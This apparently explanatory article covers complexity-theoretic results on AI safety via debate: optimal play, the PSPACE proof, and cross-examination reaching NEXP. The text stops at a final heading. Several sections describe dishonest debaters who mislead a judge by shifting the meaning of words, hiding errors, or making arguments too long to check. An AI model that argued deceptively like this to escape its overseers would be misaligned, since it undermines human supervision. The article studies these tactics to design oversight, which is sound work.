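# What complexity-theoretic results on AI safety via debate assume about optimal play

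## What is the debate game, and what does optimal play mean?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that can work out more than their supervisors can. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may understand much less than either of them, and the judge names a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method and supported it with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. If a fast algorithm takes the judge's place and both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems. How much this result covers depends on the exact meanings it gives to "fast", "perfectly" and "settle".

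Debate was meant to fill a gap in the usual ways of training AI systems. A system can learn some tasks from human demonstrations, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper. People can grade other tasks that they can't perform. Most can tell a good backflip by a simulated robot from a bad one, for example, though few could steer the robot through it. But people can't grade some answers unaided, because the answers are too hard to follow or have flaws too subtle to spot. A recent example is the 166-page proof about fluid equations that OpenAI announced in September 2026. Mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but still found it very hard to read.

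One could train a second system to point out flaws, but a claimed flaw may be mistaken, and so may the objection to it. Irving and colleagues (2018) describe debate as the natural limit of this regress, in which two systems keep answering each other until the dispute is small enough for a person to decide. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give much the same reason for using debate, which is that a comparatively small amount of human feedback has to supervise increasingly complex models.

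### The rules of the game

In its simplest version the game has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each maximises its own probability of winning.

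A human judge also needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters learn by self-play, as the program AlphaZero learned Go. A system plays against a copy of itself many times and adjusts towards whatever wins. After training, the user can stop at step 2 and take the answer, since the debates have already supplied the training signal. Whether that signal favours true answers depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

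"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on vacation, with Alice answering Alaska and Bob answering Bali. A judge who stopped there would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind.

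The considerations, such as beaches, February temperatures or the case for Hawaii, form a tree with every reply to them and every reply to those replies. The whole tree is far too large to show to a person, but a debate follows only one path down it. The rules have to be strict for this to work. If Alice answers the Bali proposal by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, she should lose, because she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

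### Replacing the judge with an algorithm

Nobody can prove theorems about a human judge, so Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm, H. The question q now has a yes-or-no answer. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and they alternate statements. H reads the question and the whole exchange, and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does.

H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the question. For a question 100 symbols long, n³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many for any computer to finish. The debate must also have polynomial length, or H could not read all of it. Whoever designs the debate must choose one H to judge every question in a problem.

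Irving and colleagues give the debaters unlimited computing power, so the judge's limited computing power is the only constraint left in the model. An unbounded debater finds a winning move whenever one exists, however long the search would take. Substituting H for a human judge also removes everything that makes people unreliable as judges, since H has no prior beliefs, never loses track of the argument, and applies its rule without error.

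### The classes of problems

A "problem" here is a collection of yes-or-no questions of the same kind, and a complexity class is a set of problems that need similar resources to solve. Each class below corresponds to a different amount of help for the judge.

P contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. One example is deciding whether a road map contains a route of less than 100 kilometres between two towns, which route-finding software does quickly even on large maps. H needs no debaters for such problems.

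NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short proof, or witness, that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. An example is whether a couple can seat their wedding guests at ten tables so that no two feuding relatives share one. Finding a plan may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished plan against the list of feuds. Here Alice makes one statement x, the seating plan, and Bob says nothing. The answer is yes exactly when ∃x H(q, x) = 1, where ∃ means "there exists". Irving and colleagues compare P to supervised learning, in which people supply the answers, and NP to reinforcement learning with a single system, in which people only grade the system's answers.

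If Bob may reply once, the game covers the class Σ₂P, whose problems have the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where ∀ means "for all". An example is whether there is an itinerary through Alaska that no other itinerary beats. Alice names an itinerary, Bob looks for a better one, and H compares the two. If Alice then gets another turn, the class is Σ₃P. This class includes the question of whether there is an itinerary that, whichever flights the airline cancels, can be rebooked to get the family home by Sunday. Each fixed number k of alternating turns has its own class ΣₖP, and NP is the case k = 1. Together these classes form the polynomial hierarchy, PH.

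PSPACE contains the problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding which player can force a win from a given Go position, on a board of any size, if the rules cap the number of moves at some polynomial in that size. An algorithm can try every line of play, one after another, and reuse the same memory each time, which takes exponential time but only polynomial memory. In a debate, this means the number of turns may now grow with the length of the question.

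NEXP is larger again. Its yes-answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and may take exponential time to check. Suppose a builder has a few designs of tile with coloured edges and wants to know whether they can cover a square floor so that touching edges match. The question is short because it only lists the designs and gives the side of the floor as a number. Each extra digit in that number makes the floor a hundred times larger, so a full tiling plan, which would prove a yes-answer, can be exponentially longer than the question. Cross-examination is a rule that lets a debater question a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later course of the debate. It extends the class of problems the game can decide from PSPACE to NEXP.

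Complexity theorists have proved that each class in this list contains the one before it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PH ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ NEXP.

The sign ⊆ allows the two classes to be equal. Theorists have proved that P and NEXP differ, so at least one of the steps between them must be a real increase. Nobody has shown which, though most theorists expect that every step is. In particular, P ≠ PSPACE is a conjecture. If it were false, a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer every PSPACE question without a debate. Irving and colleagues write at one point that the counting class #P lies strictly inside PSPACE, but this is also unproved.

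Progress on P versus PSPACE has been slow. In *Simulating Time with Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) showed that some problems solvable in linear memory need nearly quadratic time on a standard model of a computer. He claimed only "a little progress" on P versus PSPACE, since separating the two classes would require ruling out every polynomial time bound. A proof that P ≠ NP would also prove P ≠ PSPACE. The closest recent result is a machine-checked proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, which Anthropic published in November 2026. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, it leaves P versus NP unresolved.

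### Strategies, optimal play and the value of a game

A strategy specifies what one debater will say after every possible course of the debate, including courses that never happen. The two debaters' strategies together determine the transcript, and the transcript determines H's verdict. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a formal version that also covers judges who toss coins. It defines a separate game for each question, in which one player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts and the other's is one minus that probability.

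Optimal play means that each debater uses a strategy that does as well as possible against the best possible opponent. The value of the game is the result when both sides play this way. With a judge who tosses no coins, the value is 1 if Alice can force a win and 0 if Bob can. One of them always can, because by Zermelo's theorem one player has a forced win in any finite game with alternating moves, no hidden information, no chance and no draws. Backward induction identifies that player by working from the ends of the game back to the beginning.

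A very small debate shows the method. Alice says 0 or 1, then Bob does, then Alice does again, so there are eight possible debates. If Alice opened with 0, H declares her the winner when her last bit equals Bob's. If she opened with 1, H declares her the winner when Bob said 0, regardless of her last bit.

| Alice opens | Bob replies | Winner if Alice ends with 0 | Winner if Alice ends with 1 | Value before Alice's last move |
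|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Alice | Bob | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | Bob | Alice | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Alice | Alice | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Bob | Bob | 0 |

In the last column, a position is worth 1 if at least one of Alice's two possible final moves wins. Bob moves just before her and picks the reply with the lower value. If Alice opened with 0, both replies lead to positions worth 1, so the opening is worth 1. If she opened with 1, Bob replies 1 and the opening is worth 0. Alice picks the better opening, so the whole game is worth 1. Her winning strategy is to open with 0 and then copy Bob.

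Alice can still lose if she makes a mistake. If she opens with 1, an optimal Bob beats her. If she opens with 0, Bob replies with 1 and she ends with 0, she loses from a position she could have won. If she picks each move by coin toss, she wins only one game in four against an optimal Bob, even though the value of the game is still 1.

Bob loses to a perfect Alice whatever he says, so by the definition every strategy of his is optimal. Optimal play therefore constrains only the side that can win.

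When there are only eight possible debates, a person can find the winning strategy by hand. With ten statements of 20 bits each, there are 2²⁰⁰ possible debates, roughly 10⁶⁰, which is too many for any physical machine to work back through. Some games have a shortcut, like the copying rule above, but the definition of optimal play does not require one. The debaters are guaranteed to find the winning moves anyway because they are assumed to have unlimited computing power. For the practical version of the game, Irving and colleagues refer to Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone. They do so because some variants have the debaters speak simultaneously, and because a debater of limited capacity may in effect be playing with hidden information even when it can see everything.

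### What it means for optimal play to solve a problem

Let L be the set of questions whose correct answer is yes. Optimal play with judge H solves L if, for every question q, the value of the game equals the correct answer. Written out, with Alice's statements as x and Bob's as y, this makes two demands:

- if q is in L, then ∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ … H(q, x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁, …) = 1;
- if q is not in L, then ∀x₀ ∃y₀ ∀x₁ ∃y₁ … H(q, x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁, …) = 0.

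When the answer is yes, Alice has a statement that wins against every reply. When the answer is no, Bob has a winning reply to whatever Alice says. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the same condition when they say that the honest side can always force the correct outcome, whatever strategy the dishonest side uses. The condition must hold for every question, so a judge under whom the game's value is wrong for even one question does not solve L.

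Every judge solves some problem in this sense, because every game has a value. Suppose H ignores the debate and always outputs 1. Then the value is 1 for all questions, the debaters play optimally whatever they do, and the judge solves the useless problem in which every answer is yes. So a theorem about debate is useful when it shows that a judge solves a problem someone cares about. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a judge that solves it.

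The definition concerns the value of the game, but a person watching a debate sees only one transcript. If the correct answer is yes and Alice follows her winning strategy, the verdict is yes even if Bob plays badly. But an onlooker who doesn't know the answer can't tell which debater had the winning strategy, and so has to trust that both played well. Beth Barnes, who tested debate rules with human players, made the same point in an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, saying that a win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the opponent has played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. In the eight-debate game, the correct answer is yes, but if Alice says 0, Bob says 1 and Alice says 0, H applies its rule correctly and announces no.

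## How does the proof that debate reaches PSPACE work?

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem L in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge H so that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length solves L. In a two-sentence proof, they cite a textbook theorem that every such L corresponds to a chain of alternating "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers with a polynomial-time check at the end, then observe that such a chain describes a debate. Nearly all of the mathematics is in the textbook theorem, which complexity theorists proved in the 1970s.

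### One more statement, one more quantifier

Each statement in the debate adds one quantifier to the chain. With no statements, H(q) gives P. A statement from Alice turns it into ∃x H(q, x), which gives NP, and a reply from Bob turns that into ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which gives Σ₂P.

An opponent helps because some true claims have no obvious short proof. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005) describes the example that led Albert Meyer and his student Larry Stockmeyer to define the polynomial hierarchy in 1972. They asked whether a given Boolean formula, which combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", is as short as any equivalent one. Alice can't easily prove alone that a formula is this short, because she would have to rule out every shorter formula. In a debate, Bob proposes a shorter formula that he says is equivalent, and Alice only has to name values for the variables on which the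 two formulas disagree. H then evaluates both formulas on those values. Bob speaks first, so the quantifiers come in the order ∀y ∃x.

A fixed number of statements is probably not enough for all of PSPACE. If the whole polynomial hierarchy equalled PSPACE, Fortnow notes, it would collapse to one of its levels. Some fixed number of statements, perhaps seven, could then replace debates of any polynomial length, which most theorists doubt. The theorem therefore lets the number of statements grow with the length of the question:

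∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

It still needs a proof that formulas like this cover PSPACE, since the definition of PSPACE concerns memory and mentions neither turns nor opponents.

### Turning memory into turns

Let M be an algorithm that solves L with little memory. A configuration of M is a complete snapshot of its computation at one moment, and s is the number of bits needed to write one down, which is polynomial in the length of q. There are at most 2ˢ configurations. If M returned to an earlier one, it would loop forever, so it must finish within 2ˢ steps. Therefore q is in L exactly when M, started on q, reaches an accepting configuration within 2ˢ steps.

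No polynomial-time judge can follow that many steps. Two debaters can narrow the dispute by repeatedly halving it, a technique that complexity theorists credit to Savitch.

1. Alice names an accepting configuration B and claims that M gets there from its starting configuration A within 2ˢ steps.
2. She names a halfway configuration C. She now claims that M gets from A to C within half the steps, and from C to B within the other half.
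3. Bob picks the half that he disputes.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that half, s times in all, until the claim concerns a single step of M.
5. H declares Alice the winner if B is an accepting configuration and the last claim agrees with M's rules.

If the answer is yes, Alice names configurations that M really passes through, so both halves of every claim are true. The last claim then passes H's check whichever half Bob picks each time.

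If the answer is instead no, Alice's opening claim is false. Whatever C she names, at least one of the two halves is false, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob picks a false half every time, so the last claim is also false and H rejects it. The value of the game therefore equals the correct answer for every question, as the definition of solving L requires.

If M's configurations take 100 bits, it may run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰. The debate has 100 rounds, and in each one Alice gives a 100-bit configuration and Bob makes a one-bit choice. With Alice's opening statement, the debate totals 10,200 bits. At the end, H checks one step of M.

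The same argument translates into formulas. Write Rᵢ(A, B) for the claim that M gets from A to B within 2ⁱ steps. The obvious way to express the halving is

Rᵢ(A, B) = ∃C [Rᵢ₋₁(A, C) and Rᵢ₋₁(C, B)].

As Rao (2018), in *Lecture 12*, points out, this version contains two copies of the smaller formula, so its size doubles at each level and becomes exponential after s levels. A "for all" avoids the doubling:

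Rᵢ(A, B) = ∃C, for both pairs (X, Y) = (A, C) and (X, Y) = (C, B): Rᵢ₋₁(X, Y).

Only one copy of the smaller formula remains. In the debate, the "for all" is Bob's choice of a half. This also keeps the debate short, because Alice commits to both halves but they debate only the one Bob chooses.

Writing each statement as individual bits and H's final check as a Boolean formula gives a quantified Boolean formula such as ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ φ(x₁, x₂, x₃), in which each variable is true or false. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed that deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any other PSPACE problem into it.

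Irving and colleagues point out that if M simulates something random, such as the weather, Alice could choose the noise herself in the halving debate, so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. The debate would then show that the result was possible, when the user wanted to know what was typical. Putting the random numbers into the question makes the simulation deterministic, so the theorem applies again, but they doubt that realistic systems could learn to play the resulting debate, especially if the simulated process is chaotic.

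### Alternating machines

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer generalized the link between memory and quantifiers in *Alternation* (1981). An ordinary algorithm has one possible next configuration at each step, while their alternating machine may have several. An "existential" configuration leads to acceptance if at least one of its successors does, and a "universal" configuration only if all of them do. They proved that alternating machines running in polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. An alternating machine needs time proportional to S² to reproduce a computation that uses memory S. Similarly, 100 bits of memory in the example above became a debate of about 100² bits.

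Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes alternating polynomial time as a contest between two players with unlimited computing power, who "argue" for polynomially many rounds before a polynomial-time referee decides who is right. This is the debate game with an algorithm as judge. Irving and colleagues proposed the game for AI safety twenty years later. Their contribution was to interpret the players as AI systems in training and the referee as a stand-in for a human.

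### Where the proof uses optimal play

An alternating machine follows all of its branches. Chandra and colleagues compare it to a process that starts a copy of itself for every possible next configuration, waits for the copies' answers, and combines them. A debate follows only one branch, so the proof relies on the debaters playing optimally to choose it correctly.

"∃C" is true if a suitable C exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Turning the formula into a debate therefore means replacing "there exists" with Alice, who finds a winning statement whenever there is one, and "for all" with Bob, who finds a refutation whenever there is one. Both debaters are unbounded and play optimally. The proof can't drop the assumption of optimal play, because that is what the quantifiers mean in the debate.

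If Alice gives up any search after a billion steps, her turn corresponds to "Alice's search turns up a C such that …" instead of "there is a C such that …". The formula with "there is" still has the right truth value, because that depends only on M. But the debate now computes something else, so the textbook theorem doesn't apply to it. A guarantee for limited debaters needs a separate argument and usually different debate rules.

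The judge will decide correctly as long as the side with the correct answer plays well. The theorem assumes optimal play from both sides because a judge who already knew which side was correct would not need the debate.

Earlier theorists used the same assumption, sometimes without drawing attention to it. Feigenbaum writes that the referee "always" accepts when the answer is yes, and adds in brackets that this means the first player has a winning strategy. Only the bracketed version is accurate, since a player who has a winning strategy can still fail to follow it and lose. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, more explicitly required a correct verdict "under the best strategies" of the two players. They also noted that the players gain nothing by tossing coins, because a game without hidden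 information always has optimal strategies without randomness.

Condon and colleagues represent a strategy as a tree with one branch wherever the player moves and a branch for every possible move by the opponent. In the 100-round debate about M, Bob makes 100 one-bit choices, so a complete strategy for Alice covers 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of replies. She needn't write it all down, because she can work out each halfway configuration by running M, but finding the first one may take 2⁹⁹ steps. Bob has to do similar work, which he can do by running M from A to see whether C turns up in time. If it does, the first half is true and he disputes the second.

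Irving and colleagues call the complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. They infer from the theorem that the judge's limited ability need not restrict which questions debate can settle, leaving the debaters' abilities and training as the constraint.

### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the division of labour with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some large number. For example, suppose Alice has to argue that there are exactly seven primes up to 16, when there are actually six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She splits the range into two halves and states a count for each, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they keep splitting the chosen half until one number is left.

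| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | True counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9 to 12 |
| 9 to 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9 to 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

At the end Alice is committed to the claim that 9 is prime. H checks that her counts add up (4 + 3 = 7, 2 + 1 = 3, and so on), tests whether 9 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 3, and names Bob the winner.

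Alice could instead have put the extra prime in the lower half by claiming five primes from 1 to 8 and two from 9 to 16. Bob would then have disputed that half. At every step, her two counts must add up to a total that is too high, so at least one of them is too high. If the question had been whether there are exactly six primes, she could have given the true count each time, and Bob would have had no winning reply. An error of one in a range of billions leads to a false claim about a single number just as surely as a larger error does.

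The judge, H, does only four additions and one primality test, and never learns how many primes there are between 1 and 8. Bob has to know much more. Before his first choice he needs the true count for one of the two halves, which means examining eight numbers if he tests them one by one. If he finds that Alice's count for 1 to 8 is correct, the error must be in her count for 9 to 16. He then has to examine four numbers, then two, then one, for a total of 15 tests. For numbers up to 2ⁿ, Bob needs 2ⁿ − 1 tests with this method, while the judge needs n additions and one test.

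With numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, Bob would need about 10⁶⁰ tests. The fastest prime-counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly the square root of that, or 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second about 30,000 years. To count the primes in a range, this method counts all the primes below each end and subtracts. If the dispute stays among the largest numbers, Bob must therefore repeat nearly all of this work for each of about a hundred choices in the first half of the debate. The judge still does 200 additions and one primality test, which an ordinary computer finishes in a fraction of a second.

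The theorem assumes Bob knows all of these counts without having to compute them. If he picks a true half at any point, Alice again has a claim she can defend.

### Why plain debate stops at PSPACE

Conversely, any problem that optimal play solves under these rules is in PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can compute the value of every such game.

The algorithm is a backtracking search. The debate of ten 20-bit statements has 2²⁰⁰ possible transcripts. The search starts by running H on the all-zeros transcript, then changes the last bit and runs H again. By backward induction, the two verdicts give the value of the position before that bit. The search keeps this one-bit result, erases the rest of its work, and moves back to the previous bit.

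At any moment, the algorithm needs memory only for the current transcript, at most one earlier result for each of the 200 bits, and running H. It can therefore go through all 2²⁰⁰ transcripts with about 400 bits plus the memory for H. This would take an astronomical amount of time, but PSPACE limits only memory. Rao proves the same fact for quantified Boolean formulas. A formula with n variables needs only a little more memory than one with n − 1, because the algorithm can reuse the memory from a variable's first value when it tries the second.

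A debater can use the same search to play the game by computing the value of each possible next bit and choosing the better one. Polynomial memory and exponential time between statements are enough for this, so the debaters in the theorem don't need unlimited computing power. The search is also a recursion of polynomial depth, and Irving and colleagues use this description of PSPACE to relate debate to amplification, a method in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions for the AI system. They expect the two methods to have similar capabilities, at least in theory.

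The ceiling depends on the limit on the debate's length. Fortnow gives the example of checkers on a board of any size. With a polynomial cap on the number of turns, deciding who can force a win is PSPACE-complete. The actual rules have no such cap, which makes the problem complete for exponential time, a class that contains PSPACE and that most theorists believe is larger. A debate can't gain power by dropping the cap, because H wouldn't have time to read an exponentially long transcript.

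Debate still reaches PSPACE when the judge reads only a small part of the transcript. Condon and colleagues proved that a judge who tosses a few coins and reads a constant number of bits can decide every PSPACE problem with high probability, if the players encode their statements with enough redundancy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues obtained a similar result without coins. In their version, Alice writes out every elementary step of H's computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and three of Alice's bits, for a total of log₂ m + 3 bits if H's computation takes m elementary steps.

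They illustrate the saving with a question a million bits long, which they say needs only around 20 queries. That figure is optimistic, because 20 is the logarithm of the question's length, while their upper bound depends on the length of H's computation. If the computation's length grows as the cube of the question's length, the bound is 63. The judge would still read very little, but Alice would have to write out 10¹⁸ steps and Bob would have to find the faulty one.

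The search can compute the value of the game no matter what H reads, because both debaters see everything that has been said and each position therefore has its own value. Debate can go beyond PSPACE only if the rules hide some information from one of the players.

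## How does cross-examination extend the result to NEXP?

Cross-examination hides the later part of a debate from a copy of one of the debaters. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues proposed the rule in *Writeup* in 2020 because, in their trial debates on physics questions at OpenAI, dishonest debaters kept escaping by changing what their words meant.

### The ambiguity problem

Suppose Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She says that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Bob can make only one objection. If he disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. If he objects that she has counted 5 twice, she replies that "between" excludes 5. No single meaning of "between" supports all three replies, but Alice has to give only one of them.

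Bob can prevent this by asking, before he chooses, whether she includes 5. This fails when clarifying the meaning takes more words than the debate allows. Barnes and colleagues allowed 250 characters for an argument, and even "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable readings, depending on whether the iceberg included the air bubble inside it.

The formal version of the problem uses a machine M that runs for 2ⁿ steps and whose configurations are longer than the whole transcript. Alice can therefore only describe a configuration, whereas in the halving debate for PSPACE she wrote out a complete halfway configuration in every round.

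In the first round, Bob can still find a false half of Alice's claim to dispute. The question gives the starting configuration A, and Alice claims that M ends in some simple configuration C, such as a blank tape with the word "yes" on it. Running M forward from A gives one halfway configuration. If M's steps can be reversed, running it backward from C gives another. Because Alice's claim is false, the two differ in at least one bit. Bob asks her for that bit and disputes whichever half her answer makes false.

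Two rounds later, Alice claims that M gets from X to Y and from Y to Z, where X, Y and Z are all vague descriptions. Exponentially many readings of Y may fit some reading of X, and exponentially many may fit some reading of Z, even though no reading of Y fits both. Each question from Bob settles one bit, so a polynomial number of questions leaves nearly all of the readings open. Alice waits until Bob has chosen one half of the claim, then adopts a reading that makes that half true.

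### Questioning a copy that has not seen the rest

Under the new rule, Bob may pick any earlier statement of Alice's and question a copy of her from the moment she made it. He may ask several fresh copies the same question and show the judge whichever answers he chooses. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's attention. Alice may question copies of Bob in the same way.

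In the debate about M, this works as follows.

1. Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate, "What is bit i of the configuration after step k?"
2. The copy doesn't know which half Bob has disputed since then, so its answer can't depend on that. Its answers for every i and k make up a table that Alice has in effect committed to before the debate begins.
3. Bob plays the halving debate as if she had written the table out. He always disputes a half that contains an illegal step, until one step is left.
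4. A single step of M involves only a few bits, and Alice must now state them to the judge.
5. If she states the bits in her table, the judge sees that the step breaks M's rules. If she changes one to make the step legal, Bob asks a copy from the start for that bit and shows the judge the contradiction.

If M runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps and each configuration has 2¹⁰⁰ bits, the table has about 10⁶⁰ entries. Nobody writes out the whole table, and the judge sees only a few of its entries.

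### A debate about tiles

M is deterministic, so its input determines its whole computation. A problem in NEXP also allows an exponentially long proof, which Alice has to find, and cross-examination can commit her to that proof as well. The tiling problem is a convenient example because the tiling plan is the whole proof. Here the design in one corner of the floor is also specified, and Alice claims that there is a plan in which all touching edges match.

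1. Bob names two touching squares, or the corner.
2. The judge asks ten fresh copies of Alice which design lies on the first square and ten more which design lies on the second. Each copy hears about one square only.
3. Bob wins if two copies give different designs for the same square, if the designs on the two squares clash, or if the corner has the wrong design. Otherwise Alice wins.

If a valid plan exists, all the copies answer from it and Bob can't win. If there are several, the copies can use the first one in alphabetical order. If no valid plan exists, every set of fixed answers contains a clash or a wrong corner, and Bob names it. The judge compares at most 20 answers even if the floor is 10³⁰ tiles wide. Since a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any problem in NEXP into a tiling question of this kind, such debates can decide every problem in the class.

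Alice could also answer at random. Bob then considers the plan that uses her most likely design for each square. This plan has a flaw too, so he names two squares where it clashes. To escape, Alice needs all ten copies to agree about each square, and on at least one of the squares they must agree on a design other than the most likely one. Any such design has a probability of at most one half, so the chance of ten copies agreeing on one is at most 1 in 512. This could happen on either square, so Alice's chance of escaping is at most 1 in 256.

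Barnes and colleagues assume that Alice's copies give a particular value for each bit more than half the time. This is a mild condition, because a bit has only two values, so one must be more likely unless the odds are exactly even. Even odds don't help Alice either, since ten copies tossing fair coins all agree with probability 1/512. But both calculations assume that the copies randomize independently.

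*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* contains a more explicit theorem. Its definition of cross-examination lets all parties question independent copies of both debaters and lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript. Alice writes out a computation of T steps, Bob gives the location of a mistake, and the judge checks that location. The judge's work grows with log T, which is proportional to n when T = 2ⁿ. The theorem is mainly about computations short enough for the debaters to carry out, but the same protocol gives NEXP if the debaters are unbounded and Alice may add an exponentially long proof.

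Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used "cross-examination" for this same division of labour, but their debates don't go beyond PSPACE, apart from extra advice the judge may have for each length of question.

### Does debate with cross-examination equal NEXP?

Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination lets debate solve problems in NEXP, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes its power as extending to "all of NEXP". Both are claims of containment, meaning that every problem in NEXP has a judge that solves it. Equality would also require that debate with cross-examination solves no problems outside NEXP.

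If either debater may be cross-examined, debate probably does not equal NEXP. For example, if the question is whether a floor is impossible to tile, a tiling plan is a long proof that the answer is no. Bob claims to have such a plan, and Alice looks for a clash in it, so the same rules settle the question with the roles reversed. Problems whose no-answers have exponentially long proofs form the class coNEXP. Debate with cross-examination on both sides contains both NEXP and coNEXP, so it can equal NEXP only if the two classes are the same, and most theorists expect them to differ.

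*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) gives an exact result for a closely related game, in which the players send their moves through the judge and may not see or remember everything. In the paper's terms, a debater whose copies answer separate questions is one player with imperfect recall, who answers each question without remembering the others. Feigenbaum summarises the results in a later survey.

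| What the players lack | Problems the game can decide |
|---|---|
| Nothing | PSPACE |
| Both miss some moves but remember all they have seen | EXP (exponential time) |
| Alice forgets earlier rounds | NEXP |
| Bob forgets earlier rounds | coNEXP |
| Both forget earlier rounds | An "almost-tight" characterisation |

The upper limit in the third row is easy to see if Alice tosses no coins. Her strategy is then an exponentially long table that lists one answer to each question she might be asked. The table can serve as the proof of a yes-answer because Bob remembers everything and an exponential-time algorithm can work out his best play against it.

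Merely hiding messages is less powerful. *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, by Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, studies debates in which Bob can hide some of his statements from Alice. If Alice remembers everything she has seen and neither player randomises, a polynomial-time judge still decides only the problems in PSPACE. This is because Bob can leave his hidden statements until the end without losing anything, which makes the game equivalent to a plain debate.

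When Alice forgets, by contrast, the proof that debate stops at PSPACE no longer works. That proof relies on a backtracking search, which in a plain debate can choose Alice's best move at each position separately because no other position uses that choice. If she forgets, she has to give the same answer about a square in every debate where Bob might ask about it, so the search can no longer settle one branch, erase its work and go on to the next.

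### What the debaters have to know

The plain debate result already assumed that Bob can find a false claim whenever there is one. In the tiling debate, he has to find one clash on a floor that may have 10⁶⁰ squares. An honest Alice has a task at least as hard, because she has to find a plan for the entire floor, and every copy of her has to find the same one. In plain debate, both sides could play perfectly with polynomial memory and exponential time, but no comparable method is known for finding an exponentially long proof. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that real debaters can't handle objects of this size, and describe how a dishonest debater might exploit this with an argument too long for either side to check.

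Bob also has to know what Alice's copies will say before he asks them, because he can question only a few copies, not one for each of 10⁶⁰ squares. In plain debate he didn't need to know this in advance, because he could see the statement he was answering. Barnes and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that the debaters are copies of each other, so "they know everything the other knows". Bob knows Alice's answer to a question if she answers consistently, and the probability of each answer if she answers at random.

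This argument is weaker than it looks because two copies of a system, despite having the same abilities, may have spent their time on different work. A copy told to defend a tiling plan would have reason to study the plan, while a copy told to attack it might study something else. Unlimited computing power removes this difference in knowledge only if Alice keeps no secrets, since Bob can then simulate her in full.

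The copies must also be unable to coordinate. This seems fairly easy in software, because a developer can query the same language model with the later messages removed from its context. It's much harder with people. Barnes and colleagues suggest teams of two, with one member of each team leaving the room. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the debate, Bob's partner comes in, sees only the earlier part, and answers the same question. Alice's team wins the debate if her partner then correctly guesses which answer came from Bob's partner.

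They had not tested this method, and a reader of the post soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose should challenge even without grounds for suspicion. Another of their suggestions relies on good faith. When a debater gives an unexpected answer about an earlier statement, the players go back to that point and replay the debate with the answer fixed. A player who is about to lose could abuse this by going back repeatedly.

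### Rock-paper-scissors in teams

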